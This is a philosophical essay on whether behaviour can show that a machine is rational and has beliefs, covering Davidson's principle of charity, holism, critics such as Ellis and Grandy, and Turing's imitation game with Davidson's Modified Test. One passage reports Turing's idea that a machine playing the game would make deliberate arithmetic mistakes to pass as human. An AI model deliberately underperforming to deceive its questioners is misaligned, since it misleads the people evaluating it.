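# Whether behavioural tests can show that a machine is rational and has beliefs: Davidson's criterion and Turing's test

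## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Philosophers disagree about whether behaviour alone can show that a machine is rational and has beliefs. For example, a traveller asks a machine where Turin is, and it answers "Turin is in Italy". She then asks for a flight there on Tuesday morning, and the machine books a seat on the right flight. Most people would find it natural to say that the machine believed that Turin is in Italy. What would justify that?

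A departures board also displays correct information about flights to Turin, and nobody credits it with beliefs. A human travel agent who gave the same answer and made the same booking as the machine would certainly have the belief. Whether the matching behaviour shows that the machine has it too depends on what it is to have a belief, and on how much behaviour can reveal about beliefs.

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing, whose work helped found computer science, proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. The American philosopher Donald Davidson replied in a 1990 essay that typed conversation cannot show that a machine thinks, because it hides how the machine's words connect to things in the world.

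Today the machine in the Turin case would probably be a language model, a program that engineers train on large amounts of text to continue text. It computes how probable each possible next word or part of a word is, given the text so far, then selects one and repeats the process to produce sentences. Engineers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. They can also connect it to other software, such as an airline's booking system, so that some of its output has effects outside the conversation.

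### Beliefs, words and the world

Believing that Turin is in Italy is what philosophers call a propositional attitude. This is an attitude, such as believing, wanting, hoping or intending, towards a proposition, which is something that can be true or false and which English usually puts after the word "that". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, someone who believes that there is eggplant for dinner holds that proposition true, while someone who desires that there be eggplant for dinner wants it to be true.

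Reports of these attitudes are more finely grained than reports of what someone did. "Galileo believed that the earth moves" can be true whether or not the earth moves, as the philosophers Lepore and Ludwig point out in *Davidson*. Replacing "the earth" with "the third planet from the sun" can also turn a true report into a false one. Similarly, Turin is the capital of Piedmont, so anyone who books a flight to Turin books a flight to the capital of Piedmont, whether she knows it or not. But if she has never heard of Piedmont, she may well believe that Turin is in Italy without believing that the capital of Piedmont is. So an observer who attributes to the machine the belief that Turin is in Italy claims more than that it dealt with the right city.

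Beliefs also explain actions, but never alone. On Davidson's 1963 account, the reason for an action is a belief paired with a desire, and the pair causes the action. A travel agent books a flight because she wants her client to get to Turin and believes that the flight goes there. An agent with the same belief but a different desire might book another flight. An observer sees the booking but not the belief and desire that together caused it.

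The terms "syntax" and "semantics" are useful for discussing the machine's words. Syntax concerns the form of expressions, including which signs occur, in what order, and which strings of signs one may derive from others. Semantics concerns the relations between expressions and the world, especially what names refer to and when sentences are true. A program might contain the rule that from "X is in Y" and "Y is in Z" it should print "X is in Z". Given "Turin is in Italy" and "Italy is in Europe", it prints "Turin is in Europe". The rule would work equally well on "Blick is in Florp" and "Florp is in Dunt", since it depends only on the form of the sentences. The name "Turin" refers to a city on the river Po, but this is a semantic fact, and the rule contains nothing about the city.

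Davidson proposed to describe what a speaker's sentences mean by stating the conditions under which they are true, and he took the form for such statements from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski. An English speaker who interprets a German speaker wants a theory that yields, among endlessly many others, this one:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The theory has to cover every sentence of the language using a finite stock of words and rules, because people with finite minds understand sentences they have never met before. But "if and only if" requires only that the two sides be both true or both false, so the statement "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" also passes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains how Davidson deals with this problem. A theory that reaches the odd statement by assigning grass to "Schnee" will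 get other sentences wrong, such as "Das ist Schnee" said by a speaker pointing at a snowdrift. The interpreter therefore learns very little about a word's meaning from one sentence and needs the pattern of its use across many sentences and occasions.

### Working out meaning and belief together

The German case is easy because dictionaries exist. Davidson asked what would enable an interpreter to understand a speaker without such help. An interpreter, in his sense, is anyone who works out from evidence what another creature or machine means, believes and wants. Radical interpretation is his name for doing this with no prior knowledge of what the speaker's words mean or what the speaker believes. He adapted the idea from his teacher W. V. O. Quine, who had imagined a field linguist hearing a stranger call out "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs past. Quine's linguist writes a translation manual,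 which pairs the stranger's sentences with her own, whereas Davidson's interpreter tries to find the conditions in the world under which the stranger's sentences are true.

Davidson allows the interpreter one starting point, which is that she can tell, at least sometimes, that a speaker holds a sentence true before she knows what the sentence means.

Suppose, in a variation on Quine's example, that a hare runs by and the speaker, who is plainly sincere, says "gavroo". Perhaps "gavroo" means hare, and he believes correctly that a hare is running by. Or perhaps it means rabbit, and he has mistaken the hare for a rabbit. Both interpretations account for what he said. Knowing either his belief or the word's meaning would let the interpreter work out the other, but she knows neither. She faces the same problem with every sentence a speaker holds true. Davidson, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia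 of Philosophy, calls holding true a "vector of two forces", which here are meaning and belief.

Showing the speaker more hares will not help much by itself. If he says "gavroo" at every hare, he may mean hare, or he may mean rabbit and regularly mistake hares for rabbits. It would be better to show him a rabbit. If he then refuses to say "gavroo", the interpreter can keep the second interpretation only by supposing that he also mistakes rabbits for something else. But she can always suppose that, and add further mistakes after it, so she can keep almost any strange meaning by attributing strange beliefs to him. She therefore has to work out meaning and belief together, and she cannot do so from a record of what he says on which occasions without some further principle.

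Two statements show where the principle has to come in:

1. The speaker holds "gavroo" true at a given time if and only if a hare is passing him at that time.
2. "Gavroo" is true, as he uses it at a given time, if and only if a hare is passing him at that time.

Observation can support the first claim, which concerns only the speaker's attitude to a sentence and what is happening around him. The second claim gives the sentence's meaning. Lepore and Ludwig describe the interpreter as inferring the second from the first. She can make this inference tentatively if she assumes that most of what he holds true in plain cases like this one is true.

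### Charity and Davidson's criterion

That assumption is one part of what Davidson, following Quine, called the principle of charity, the requirement that an interpreter find the speaker largely consistent and largely right. Davidson thought that interpreting anyone would be impossible without it, so despite its name, the principle is not about being kind to the speaker.

The coherence part of charity requires the interpreter to attribute beliefs that largely fit together logically and rationally, and that also fit the speaker's wants and actions. Suppose she has worked out a few small words, and the speaker seems to insist both that there is a gavroo in the field and that there is no gavroo in the field. She should suspect her reading of "no" before she concludes that he believes a contradiction.

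The correspondence part of charity requires the attributed beliefs to be largely true of the world that speaker and interpreter share. In Davidson's later wording, which Lepore and Ludwig quote, the interpreter should take the speaker to be responding to the features of the world that she would respond to "under similar circumstances". Those circumstances include the speaker's viewpoint and his past. If he comes from an island with rabbits and no hares, and this hare was far off at dusk, the interpreter in his place would also have thought "rabbit", so the principle favours the interpretation on which he is wrong. It therefore does not require her to agree with him at every point, although some of Davidson's early formulations about maximising agreement suggest that it does.

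In practice the two parts affect each other. Suppose the interpreter has translated "gavroo" as "hare" and later, when she understands more of the language, hears the speaker explain that gavroos give birth underground to blind, hairless young. That is true of rabbits but false of hares, whose young are born with fur and open eyes. She can keep "hare" and attribute several false beliefs about hares to him, or switch to "rabbit" and attribute one mistaken sighting at dusk. She will probably switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes interpretation as adjusting meanings in the light of beliefs, and beliefs in the light of meanings, until both are stable. Any single attribution can turn out wrong along the way, but in Davidson's view the principle itself is not open to revision.

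More than one interpretation may fit everything the speaker does. Davidson accepted this and compared it to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, which use different numbers to record the same facts. The pattern that the interpretations share is what matters.

Davidson's criterion, which he also drew from charity, is that a thing has beliefs only if an interpreter can read its behaviour as showing beliefs that are largely consistent and largely true. One right answer about Turin is little evidence of such a pattern. An interpreter would want to know what else the machine says about Italy, cities and flights, whether it gives the same answers the next day, and whether its bookings match its answers.

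The words "only if" make interpretability a necessary condition of having beliefs. If no interpreter could find such a pattern in the machine's behaviour, the machine has no beliefs. But something could show the pattern and still lack beliefs, just as a passenger who needs a ticket to fly could have one and still miss the plane. A stronger form of the criterion makes interpretability sufficient as well, so that anything an interpreter can read in this way has beliefs. To show that a machine has beliefs, a behavioural test needs this stronger form or a further premise with the same effect. With the necessary condition alone, a tester can only rule machines out.

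Davidson's best-known remark about computers gives a necessary condition for thought. He wrote that a computer thinks only if a human interpreter can understand its thinking, and added that this is possible only if the machine physically resembles a person in important ways and has an appropriate history. Interpretationism, also called interpretivism, is the bolder view that having beliefs consists in being well interpreted as having them. On this view, such interpretation is both necessary and sufficient for having beliefs. Some commentators count Davidson among its defenders.

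### What belief is and what shows it

A constitutive claim about belief concerns what having a belief is, while an evidential claim concerns what gives good reason to think that something has one. Measles, for example, is infection with a certain virus. The rash is evidence of it, but people can have a similar rash without the virus. A player is checkmated, by contrast, when her king is under attack and she has no legal way out, so someone who sees this on the board sees the checkmate itself, not just evidence of it. Interpretationists think that belief is more like checkmate, except that the "board" includes a very long stretch of behaviour and its surroundings. Those who think of belief as an inner state that produces behaviour treat it as more like measles.

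The principle of charity can be read as a claim about evidence or as a claim about what believers are. On the first reading, interpreters need the principle because they have so little to go on, but it leaves open what believers are really like. Davidson also meant the second. Lepore and Ludwig trace this further claim to what they call his fundamental assumption, that the radical interpreter's standpoint is the basic one for understanding what speakers are. Given that assumption, whatever the interpreter must take for granted about a speaker is part of what it is to be a speaker, so being mostly right about the world is part of having a language and beliefs. Without it, her need to assume that the speaker is mostly right might reflect only the limits of her position.

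People who argue about machines often confuse the claim that behaviour is evidence of belief with the claim that believing consists in behaving in certain ways. Behaviour can be good evidence of belief even if belief is something over and above behaviour. Someone who holds that belief is a hidden inner state could still take a year of sensible answers and correct bookings as strong grounds for attributing it to the machine. And an interpretationist could think that ten minutes of typing is far too small a sample of the behaviour that matters. Davidson's objection to Turing's game was of this second kind. He accepted judging from the outside but thought the game lets the questioner observe too little.

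## The argument that a believer must be largely consistent and largely right

Davidson thought that anything with beliefs is largely consistent and largely right. This goes further than saying that an interpreter may have to assume as much about a speaker to start understanding him. Davidson argued for consistency and truth separately. His argument for consistency is clearest in *Representation and Interpretation*, a 1990 essay in which he asked what one would have to add to a computer before it could think.

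### Why beliefs have to fit together

Davidson did not number his steps, but the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A belief is the particular belief it is largely because of its logical relations to other beliefs and its connections with desires and actions.
2. So nothing can have just one belief. To have one, it must have a great many others.
3. If the states of a creature or machine often broke these relations, even in simple cases, they would not be the beliefs that an observer took them for, or any other beliefs.
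4. So anything that has beliefs has beliefs that largely fit together by the standards of logic and reason.
5. An interpreter has no standards to apply except her own, so she can find beliefs only in something that she can see as largely rational by her own lights.

Davidson's example of the first step is that someone who believes Tahiti is east of Honolulu should also believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If an interpreter is certain that a woman believes Tahiti is east of Honolulu, and then hears her say something that sounds like "Tahiti is west of Honolulu", the interpreter has probably misunderstood her. Davidson's reason is that a state with no tendency to occur together with the belief that Honolulu is west of Tahiti would hardly count as the belief that Tahiti is east of Honolulu. His reason does not depend on psychologists finding that people seldom contradict themselves.

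One mistake would not matter much. But suppose the woman also insists that a ship from Honolulu to Tahiti sails towards the sunset, that the sun rises over Honolulu first, and that none of this is relevant to which island is further east. It would then be hard to say what she believes about the two islands, or whether she has any thoughts about east and west.

Holism is the claim that what makes a belief the belief it is is its relations to many other beliefs. Davidson applied it to a computer that holds an airline timetable. We can learn from the computer that a certain flight leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30 am, but he denied that the computer knows this, since it doesn't know what flights are, where Turin is, or what a Tuesday is. Davidson agreed that an engineer could easily add those three facts, and in principle anything else that was missing. But three more entries would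 not turn the timetable into a set of beliefs, since each would need further beliefs around it. He thought the system would need much of the basic information that people have. It is much less obvious that a language model lacks this information, since it can answer question after question about flights, Turin and Tuesdays.

The same goes for desires. We say that a chess computer is trying to win, but Davidson thought this was only a manner of speaking. To want to win at chess, a player has to understand what winning is in general, which involves having some idea of what a rule is, what a game is, and how people can do something for its own sake. Ordinary desires also compete with one another, as when a player who wants to win also wants to go to bed, and they change with experience and weaken after repeated frustration. A program that only selects strong moves has no competing desires, so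 Davidson concluded that it does not really want to win.

Holism is too strong if it says that every relation between beliefs helps to determine what each belief is. Two people who disagreed about anything would then share no beliefs, and nobody could change her mind about one thing without changing all her other beliefs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor rejected most forms of holism about language, and such consequences are a common reason for doing so. Davidson avoids them by saying that relations "largely" identify a belief, but his view then needs an account of which relations matter most, and he never gave an exact one.

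### Whose standards the interpreter uses

Someone who thinks that Tahiti is east of Honolulu *should* think that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. This "should" expresses a norm, a standard that thinking can fail to meet. Logic provides norms for which beliefs go together, and probability theory for how far to trust a hypothesis given the evidence.

All scientists rely on norms, for instance when they prefer the simpler of two theories, but Davidson thought that interpretation involves norms in a further way. An interpreter has to reason well about her subject, as an astronomer does about black holes, but she also has to find her subject reasonable, because she identifies his beliefs by working out which ones would make sense of what he says and does. She cannot first check whether he shares her standards, since any check would require her to understand some of his thoughts already. Davidson accepted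 that her "discovery" of her own norms in him is therefore a product of the method, not an empirical finding.

Interpreters assume rationality, but the assumption does not guarantee that they will find it. If it did, finding rationality in a machine would tell us nothing. Someone who tries to interpret a departures board as a thinker will quickly run out of things to say. She can say it "believes" that the Turin flight leaves at 8:30, but nothing it does would show whether it thinks that 8:30 is early, or that people who arrive at nine will miss the flight. Because an interpreter can fail in this way, she learns something when she succeeds over a long and varied stretch of behaviour.

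### Why most beliefs have to be true

Beliefs can be consistent without being true, just as the events in a good novel fit together although most of them never happened. Davidson therefore needed a separate argument for the correspondence part of charity, and he based it on what causes beliefs.

If a man regularly holds the sentence "The coffee is ready" true when the coffee is ready, and not otherwise, an interpreter would take it to mean that the coffee is ready, by the same reasoning as with "gavroo" and the hare. So far this is only a good method for interpreters, but Davidson also claims that, in the most basic cases, what regularly causes a belief determines what it is about. If the man's state regularly comes about because the coffee is ready, and regularly sends him to the kitchen with a cup, then on Davidson's view nothing about it makes it a belief about the post, so we could not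 say that he believes each time that the post has arrived and is nearly always wrong.

If this is right, massive error is impossible. Most of someone's basic beliefs could be false only if they were about things other than their regular causes. But they are about their regular causes, so they are true when those causes produce them in the usual way. Someone can still make individual mistakes, as when the pot turns out to contain dark tea. A whole community can also be badly wrong about matters further from observation, such as what the stars are or whether there are witches. Davidson thought that such beliefs have content only because they connect with simpler, mostly true beliefs about things like lights, nights and women.

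Every belief has many causes, so the argument must explain which of them the belief is about. The ready coffee affects the man through light and nerve signals, and the causal chain also runs back from the coffee to its grower and eventually to the Big Bang. Davidson's answer was triangulation, in which two creatures respond to each other and to the same object. The man and his interpreter have different nerve signals, but the causal chains leading to each of them meet at the coffee pot. The argument that beliefs are largely true therefore depends on more than causation. Someone who thinks a solitary creature could have beliefs needs another way to pick out the right cause.

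An interpreter and a speaker could agree because they make the same mistakes. In *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge*, from the early 1980s, Davidson tried to answer this objection by imagining an interpreter who knows everything about the world and about what causes the speaker to accept each sentence. She would have to interpret him by the same method as anyone else, so she would find him largely right by her own standards. Since she knows all the facts, he would in fact be largely right. Critics pointed out that this shows only what would be true if such an interpreter existed and could understand him.

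The argument does not need an all-knowing interpreter. If beliefs get their content from their regular causes, most basic beliefs are true whether or not anyone knows everything. If they do not, an all-knowing interpreter might find that the speaker is wrong about nearly everything. Davidson later regretted introducing this interpreter.

### What he concluded about artefacts

This argument does not require a believer to be a living thing. Davidson reasoned that a person is a physical object, so people could in principle build another object just like one, and that object could think. The harder question was how much like a person an artefact has to be in order to think. He approached it by asking which features one could take away from a person and still have a thinker.

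Davidson thought that something could have thoughts without having a natural origin. Calling something made in a factory a person may be odd, but he regarded that as a question about words. He also thought that it need not be made of the same material as us. He wrote that if he found out that his fellow philosopher Daniel Dennett was made of silicon chips, he would not change his mind about Dennett's thoughts or feelings. He added that only the materials we are made of might actually be able to work the way ours do, but he left that question to the engineers.

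Size and shape were less simple, because a body very unlike ours might make it hard for us to recognise the artefact's feelings and intentions, and Davidson thought that thoughts are by nature states we can interpret. This helps to explain why he required a thinking computer to resemble a person physically in important ways. The only feature he refused to remove was the artefact's history of causal interaction with the world.

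So Davidson did not think that being a machine rules out having beliefs. He concluded that the only way to tell whether a device has them is to try to interpret its behaviour as we interpret a person's. If the argument behind it is sound, his criterion therefore gives us reason to examine what a machine does.

### Whether charity is only a working method

Jonathan Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, grants for the sake of argument almost everything Davidson claims about how an interpreter must proceed, but he thinks very little follows from it about belief itself.

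Ellis imagines a philosopher with the old-fashioned view that beliefs are objects passing across an inner stage. This philosopher can agree that outsiders, who cannot see the stage, have to assume that a speaker is rational and mostly right, but he will add that this is a fact about the outsiders' position. Ellis draws an analogy with chairs: a comfortable chair has to feel good to sit in, but it does not follow that every chair does. Likewise, perhaps an interpretable thinker has to be largely rational, but it does not follow that every thinker is largely rational.

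To get to every thinker, Davidson needs another premise, which Ellis calls (N):

For any thinking being, some possible interpreter could work out its beliefs if she knew everything it would do in any circumstances.

Davidson accepted (N), writing that "what we could not interpret is not thought", but Ellis finds his reasons for it circular. Davidson held that only creatures with language can think, which would support (N) if what such creatures mean and believe can always be interpreted. But in arguing that thought needs language, he already assumes that facts about interpreting a thinker are facts about thought.

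The argument also faces possible counterexamples. Ellis describes a man whose overriding aim is to stop anyone from identifying his thoughts, and who would rather die than reveal them. His beliefs and desires cause everything he does, but perhaps no interpreter could work out which ones, or even that he was deceiving her. The philosopher Colin McGinn imagines a person who systematically refuses to let experience shape his beliefs. McGinn agrees that nobody could interpret this person, but does not think this makes such a person impossible.

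A defender of Davidson can reply that the Tahiti argument starts from a premise about what makes a belief the belief it is, not from an interpreter. If that premise is true, it applies even to thinkers whom nobody could interpret. Ellis allows that Davidson sometimes offers grounds like this, which do not depend on interpretation. But Davidson usually says that logical relations "identify" beliefs, which can mean either that we use the relations to find out which belief someone has or that the relations make it that belief. The argument needs the second claim, which the philosopher with the inner stage would deny. He would then have to explain what makes an object on his stage a belief about Tahiti if it has no particular connection with any other belief or with anything the person does. It is hard to see what he could say, and this seems to be the best reason for accepting the premise.

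To mislead everyone all the time, the deceiver has to remember what he really believes, foresee what others will infer from each thing he does, and choose his actions accordingly, so his beliefs have to fit together very well. He is a counterexample to the claim that every thinker is interpretable, but not to the claim that every thinker is largely rational. McGinn's person is a harder case because he challenges the claim that a thinker's beliefs are largely true. Davidson would ask what connects this person's beliefs to coffee or hares if coffee and hares never affect them.

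So the coherence claim survives Ellis's criticism better than (N) does. If (N) is false, a machine could have beliefs that no interpreter can find in its behaviour. An interpreter's failure to find any would still be evidence that the machine has none, particularly if there were no sign that it was concealing anything, but it would not be proof.

### Truth or intelligible error

The American philosopher Richard Grandy made a different complaint in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). He thought interpreters should aim to make a speaker intelligible, and that making him right is sometimes a poor way to do that.

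In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says "The man with a martini is a philosopher". Paul can see a man drinking water from a martini glass, who is not a philosopher. The only person actually drinking a martini is a philosopher in the garden, out of Paul's sight. An interpreter who wanted Paul to be right would take him to have a true belief about the man in the garden. But Paul does not know that this man exists. It is much more sensible to attribute to Paul a false belief about the man in front of him, because anyone in his position could have made the same mistake. Grandy proposed the principle of humanity, under which an interpreter should attribute to a speaker a pattern of relations among beliefs, desires and the world that is as similar to her own as possible.

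The same point applies to a machine. Suppose someone has given it last year's timetable, and it gets the time of every flight from Turin wrong. An interpreter would do better to conclude that it has the wrong times, and that the old timetable explains why, than to look for a strange meaning of "8:30" that makes its answers true.

Davidson could accept all this, since his later wording of the principle of charity lets an interpreter attribute to a speaker a mistake that the interpreter would have made in the speaker's place. Little disagreement may remain in practice.

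Grandy and Davidson still differ over how much error is possible. Suppose a skilful trickster has given someone nothing but misleading evidence since birth. On Grandy's principle, an interpreter could say that the victim believes what the interpreter would believe on the same evidence, and that nearly all of it is false. Davidson would say that the victim's basic beliefs are about whatever has regularly caused them, perhaps the trickster's equipment, and are mostly true of that. The practice of interpretation does not settle which description is right. So the claim that believers are largely right depends on Davidson's argument about causes, and anyone who rejects that argument can keep charity as a method and still allow massive error.

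### People who reason badly

Psychologists have shown many times that people break simple rules of reasoning. In the best-known experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, students read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They were then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent of 142 students chose it.

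A charitable interpreter would suspect that the students misunderstood the question, perhaps taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist, which would make their answer sensible. Tversky and Kahneman checked this by changing the first option to say that Linda is a bank teller whether or not she is active in the movement. The proportion who got it wrong fell but was still more than half. So the charitable interpretation made better sense of some answers, but the evidence showed that many others were mistakes.

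This does not seem to refute Davidson, who never claimed that people reason perfectly. He wrote several essays on irrationality, and thought that only mostly rational creatures could be irrational. A departures board that shows two different times for the same flight, for example, is broken rather than irrational. The students made a mistake about probability only if they understood the question, knew what a bank teller is, and meant by "probable" roughly what the experimenters meant. The experimenters therefore have to assume a great deal of ordinary good sense in the people whose reasoning they show to be faulty.

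In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), Davidson discusses a man, borrowed from Freud, who moves a fallen branch from a path into a hedge so that nobody will trip over it. On the tram home he thinks the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he goes back and returns it to the path. Davidson adds that the man may think, all things considered, that going back is not worth the trouble. In that case he still has a good reason to go back, because the branch could endanger walkers, but he is irrational because he acts against his own overall judgement. In another example, a young man believes that he has well-shaped calves only because he would like to have them. His wish causes the belief but is not evidence for it.

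Davidson thought that such cases make sense only if a mind can have partly independent parts, each fairly coherent. Something in one part can then cause a belief or action in another without being a good reason for it. He used the same idea to explain contradictory beliefs. A man may believe that he is bald and also believe that he is not bald, if he never puts the two together. But Davidson thought that nobody can knowingly believe that he is both bald and not bald, so an interpreter who attributes that belief to someone has made a mistake.

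This may make the theory too safe. Whenever an experiment shows that people break some rule, Davidson can say that the rule was not basic, or that people generally keep it. In *Incoherence and Irrationality* (1985) he warned that there is no definite list of basic principles of rationality. He also thought that whether someone's thinking follows the most basic norms is hardly a matter for observation. The experiments therefore cannot refute him, but they limit what he can mean. A believer can fail at elementary probability, as most of us apparently do, but if Davidson is right, it cannot fail nearly everywhere at things as simple as east and west.

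### Pierre, who contradicts himself without being irrational

Saul Kripke described a different kind of contradiction in *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979). Pierre grows up in France, reads about a beautiful city called Londres, and sincerely says "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours without translating anything. He now sincerely says "London is not pretty". He has not changed his mind about Londres, because he does not know it is the city he lives in.

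It seems that Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that London is not pretty. Yet he may be an excellent logician. However carefully he examined his beliefs, he would not find the mistake without outside information, such as a map.

Davidson's account of contradictory beliefs does not fit Pierre. The man who believes both that he is bald and that he is not fails by his own standards, since he has everything he needs to notice the conflict. Pierre does not have what he needs to notice his. In *Deception and Division* Davidson says that all genuine inconsistencies are deviations from the person's own norms, so he would have to deny that Pierre's inconsistency is genuine. He could reasonably do so, because Pierre's mistake is about geography. Pierre thinks that there are two cities where there is one.

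Davidson once made a similar mistake. He lived in a row of attached houses in Princeton, and one warm afternoon he walked into the house next door. He was not surprised to find his neighbour's wife there, since she often visited. When she offered him a drink, he thought she was exceptionally kind, and he assumed that his own wife had moved the furniture. His belief that he was at home was false, but he did not think it irrational in itself. He fell short of his own standards only when he kept inventing explanations without wondering whether he was in the wrong house. Pierre would start to fall short in the same way if he found a photograph of his own street in a French book about Londres and explained it away.

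An interpreter can easily understand Pierre once she notices that he takes "Londres" and "London" to stand for different places. But she cannot judge how rational he is by listing his beliefs in her own words and counting the contradictions. Both names refer to London, so her list will contain a contradiction that he could not see. This is a problem for any test of coherence that checks only whether two answers can both be true, and not how the respondent connects them.

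### Animals without language

In an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, a dog chases a cat up a tree and keeps barking at the bottom after the cat slips away unseen. Most people would say that the dog believes the cat is up the tree. Davidson disagreed. *Demystifying Davidson* (Hutto and Satne, 2017) explains that he thought nothing the dog does would settle what it believes. It might be thinking of the cat as a cat, as an animal, or just as something to chase. What a person says or would say can separate these possibilities, but the dog cannot speak.

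He also had a more ambitious argument:

1. To have beliefs, a creature must have the concept of belief, since it must understand that it could be wrong.
2. A creature can get that concept only by communicating in language.
3. So only creatures with language have beliefs.

Both premises are doubtful. A dog that looks behind the tree when it hears a rustle seems to have corrected a mistake, and it is not clear why it would need a concept of mistakes to do so. Ellis points out that Davidson admitted in his essay *Rational Animals* that he did not know how to show the second premise. Hutto and Satne think that a weaker version of the argument is promising, but that it shows only that learning a language is one way to acquire a point of view that can be true or false.

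Davidson illustrates his reason for caution with monkeys that give a certain cry when there is danger. Sometimes one gives the cry when there is no danger, and the others run. Davidson says that the cry is a mistake only if the monkey that gave it believed there was danger. Otherwise, the monkey simply responded to something that usually accompanies danger, much as a smoke alarm responds to burnt toast. He was arguing only that this behaviour does not require us to suppose that monkeys have beliefs, not that they have none.

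The criterion requires an interpreter to be able to find a pattern of largely consistent and largely true beliefs, and it does not mention language. With a dog, she can go some way towards this. The dog looks for the cat where it last saw it and stops when it sees the cat elsewhere. She cannot decide between "cat" and "thing to chase", but Davidson allowed that more than one interpretation could fit a human speaker equally well, and he did not conclude that such speakers have no beliefs. So her uncertainty about the exact content does not by itself exclude the dog. Rival interpretations of a person do have much more in common than rival interpretations of a dog, but this seems to be a reason to think that the dog's beliefs are fewer and less definite than ours, not that it has none.

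Hutto and Satne suggest another solution, in which the dog's mind is directed at the cat and the tree without representing them in any way that could be true or false. The dog would then have a mind but no beliefs in Davidson's sense. Davidson himself complained that we have many ways to describe mindless nature and a way to describe thought, but no vocabulary for what lies in between. In a 1991 letter to one of the pair, he seemed relaxed about whether animals have "beliefs", since "one can use words as one pleases". If there are such in-between cases, a creature or machine that fails the criterion might still have a simpler kind of mind.

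### How much is "largely"?

Davidson never says how consistent or how right a believer has to be. He could hardly have given a percentage, because there is no obvious way of counting beliefs. Someone who believes that Turin is in Italy presumably also believes that it is not in France and not in Peru. If each of these counts as a separate belief, an interpreter can raise the proportion of almost anyone's beliefs that are true as high as she likes by counting more beliefs of this kind.

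So some failures must matter more than others, and Davidson clearly thought so. Failing to see that Tahiti cannot be both east and west of Honolulu is worse than getting the Linda problem wrong. But without a list of basic principles, two interpreters could agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is rational enough to have beliefs. One might excuse its confusion about directions because it reasons well about everything else, while the other might think that anything so confused cannot have beliefs about places.

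The timing of an inconsistency also matters. Davidson found it very hard to explain how someone could hold conflicting beliefs at the same time. He found believing one thing now and another later interesting but much less puzzling. A person who says on Monday that Tahiti is east of Honolulu and on Friday that it is west may have looked at a bad map on Wednesday. If a machine gives both answers within a minute, and nothing has happened in between, there is no such explanation. Researchers have measured how often language models contradict themselves, but Davidson gives no threshold to compare their results with.

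## Evidence from typed conversation alone

Typed conversation is the easiest behaviour to collect from a machine. The traveller can ask it a hundred questions about Turin, repeat one an hour later, and compare the answers. Turing's game consists entirely of such questions and answers. Davidson thought the traveller would still lack the evidence she most needs, however well the machine answered.

### The rules of Turing's game

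*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with a game for three people and no machine. A man and a woman sit in one room. An interrogator in another room, who knows them only as X and Y, sends them typed questions and must then decide which is the man. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, so if asked about his hair, he might reply that the longest strands are about nine inches long.

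A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would now decide wrongly as often as when a man and a woman play. If men fooled interrogators in 40 games out of 100, a machine would match them by doing the same. Turing did not make it quite clear whether the machine should pretend to be a woman, as the man did, or just a human being. He later put a man in the woman's place and assumed that the machine should answer as a man naturally would. Most people who have since run the test have asked machines to pass for human.

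Turing used typing to separate people's intellectual capacities from their physical ones, so that a machine would not be marked down for its appearance. The interrogator can still ask about almost anything. In Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, sets a chess problem, and asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by 100. Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

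He also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Fooling people three times in ten was his guess about what engineers would achieve by 2000, not his standard for thinking, though people often take it for the pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper about language models that imitate particular individuals, correctly distinguishes the two. By 1952 Turing was more cautious. The philosopher Cansu Akoğlan notes in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing* (2024) that he then thought a machine good enough to fool people was at least a century away.

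### Davidson's Modified Test

Critics often call Turing's test behaviourist. Behaviourism, in its strong form, holds that talk about minds either means something about observable behaviour or should be given up. Davidson (1990) rejected the charge in *Turing's test*. Turing did assume that evidence of thought must be available to someone other than the thinker, but anyone who refuses such evidence has no grounds for attributing thoughts to other people either. Turing did not define thinking in terms of letters on a screen, and he left the interrogator free to describe the replies as she liked, for example as jokes or evasions.

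Davidson objected more to the human competitor, because the result then depends on tricks and on how clever that person is. A machine might also think perfectly well even if anyone could tell it from a human being. Davidson remarked that even a pebble, wired up to give no response, would get a score, because some interrogators might take it for an especially truculent woman.

So Davidson removed the human respondent from Turing's test. In his Modified Test, one interrogator questions one object and decides whether it is thinking. He admitted that this was no longer Turing's test and was a worse way to find out how well a computer can mimic a person. But he was interested in our criteria for thought, and he believed the simpler version would show them more clearly.

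He then argued that the interrogator cannot do what the Modified Test requires of her:

1. The interrogator sees only words, so she cannot recognise the object as a thinker in the usual way, by seeing that it is a person.
2. She can therefore find out that it thinks only by finding out some of the things it thinks.
3. Its words reveal its thoughts only if it means something by them, and she can tell that it means something only if she can tell what it means.
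4. To tell what it means, she has to know how its words are connected with things and events in the world.
5. A typed conversation does not show her those connections.
6. So she cannot tell whether it thinks.

Suppose the object types "Turin is in Italy". The interrogator knows what that sentence means in English, but she doesn't yet know whether the object is speaking English or merely producing strings that look like it. Davidson agreed that such apt replies could not be an accident, and that someone's knowledge of English and of the world must lie behind them. The interrogator can rule out a hidden typist if someone truthfully tells her there isn't one. But a programmer who knew what Turin is may have given the machine rules that connect words only with other words, such as a rule that prints "Turin is in Europe". In that case the machine means nothing by what it types, even though its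 programmer understood English.

Davidson concluded that the test is inadequate because "it does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed".

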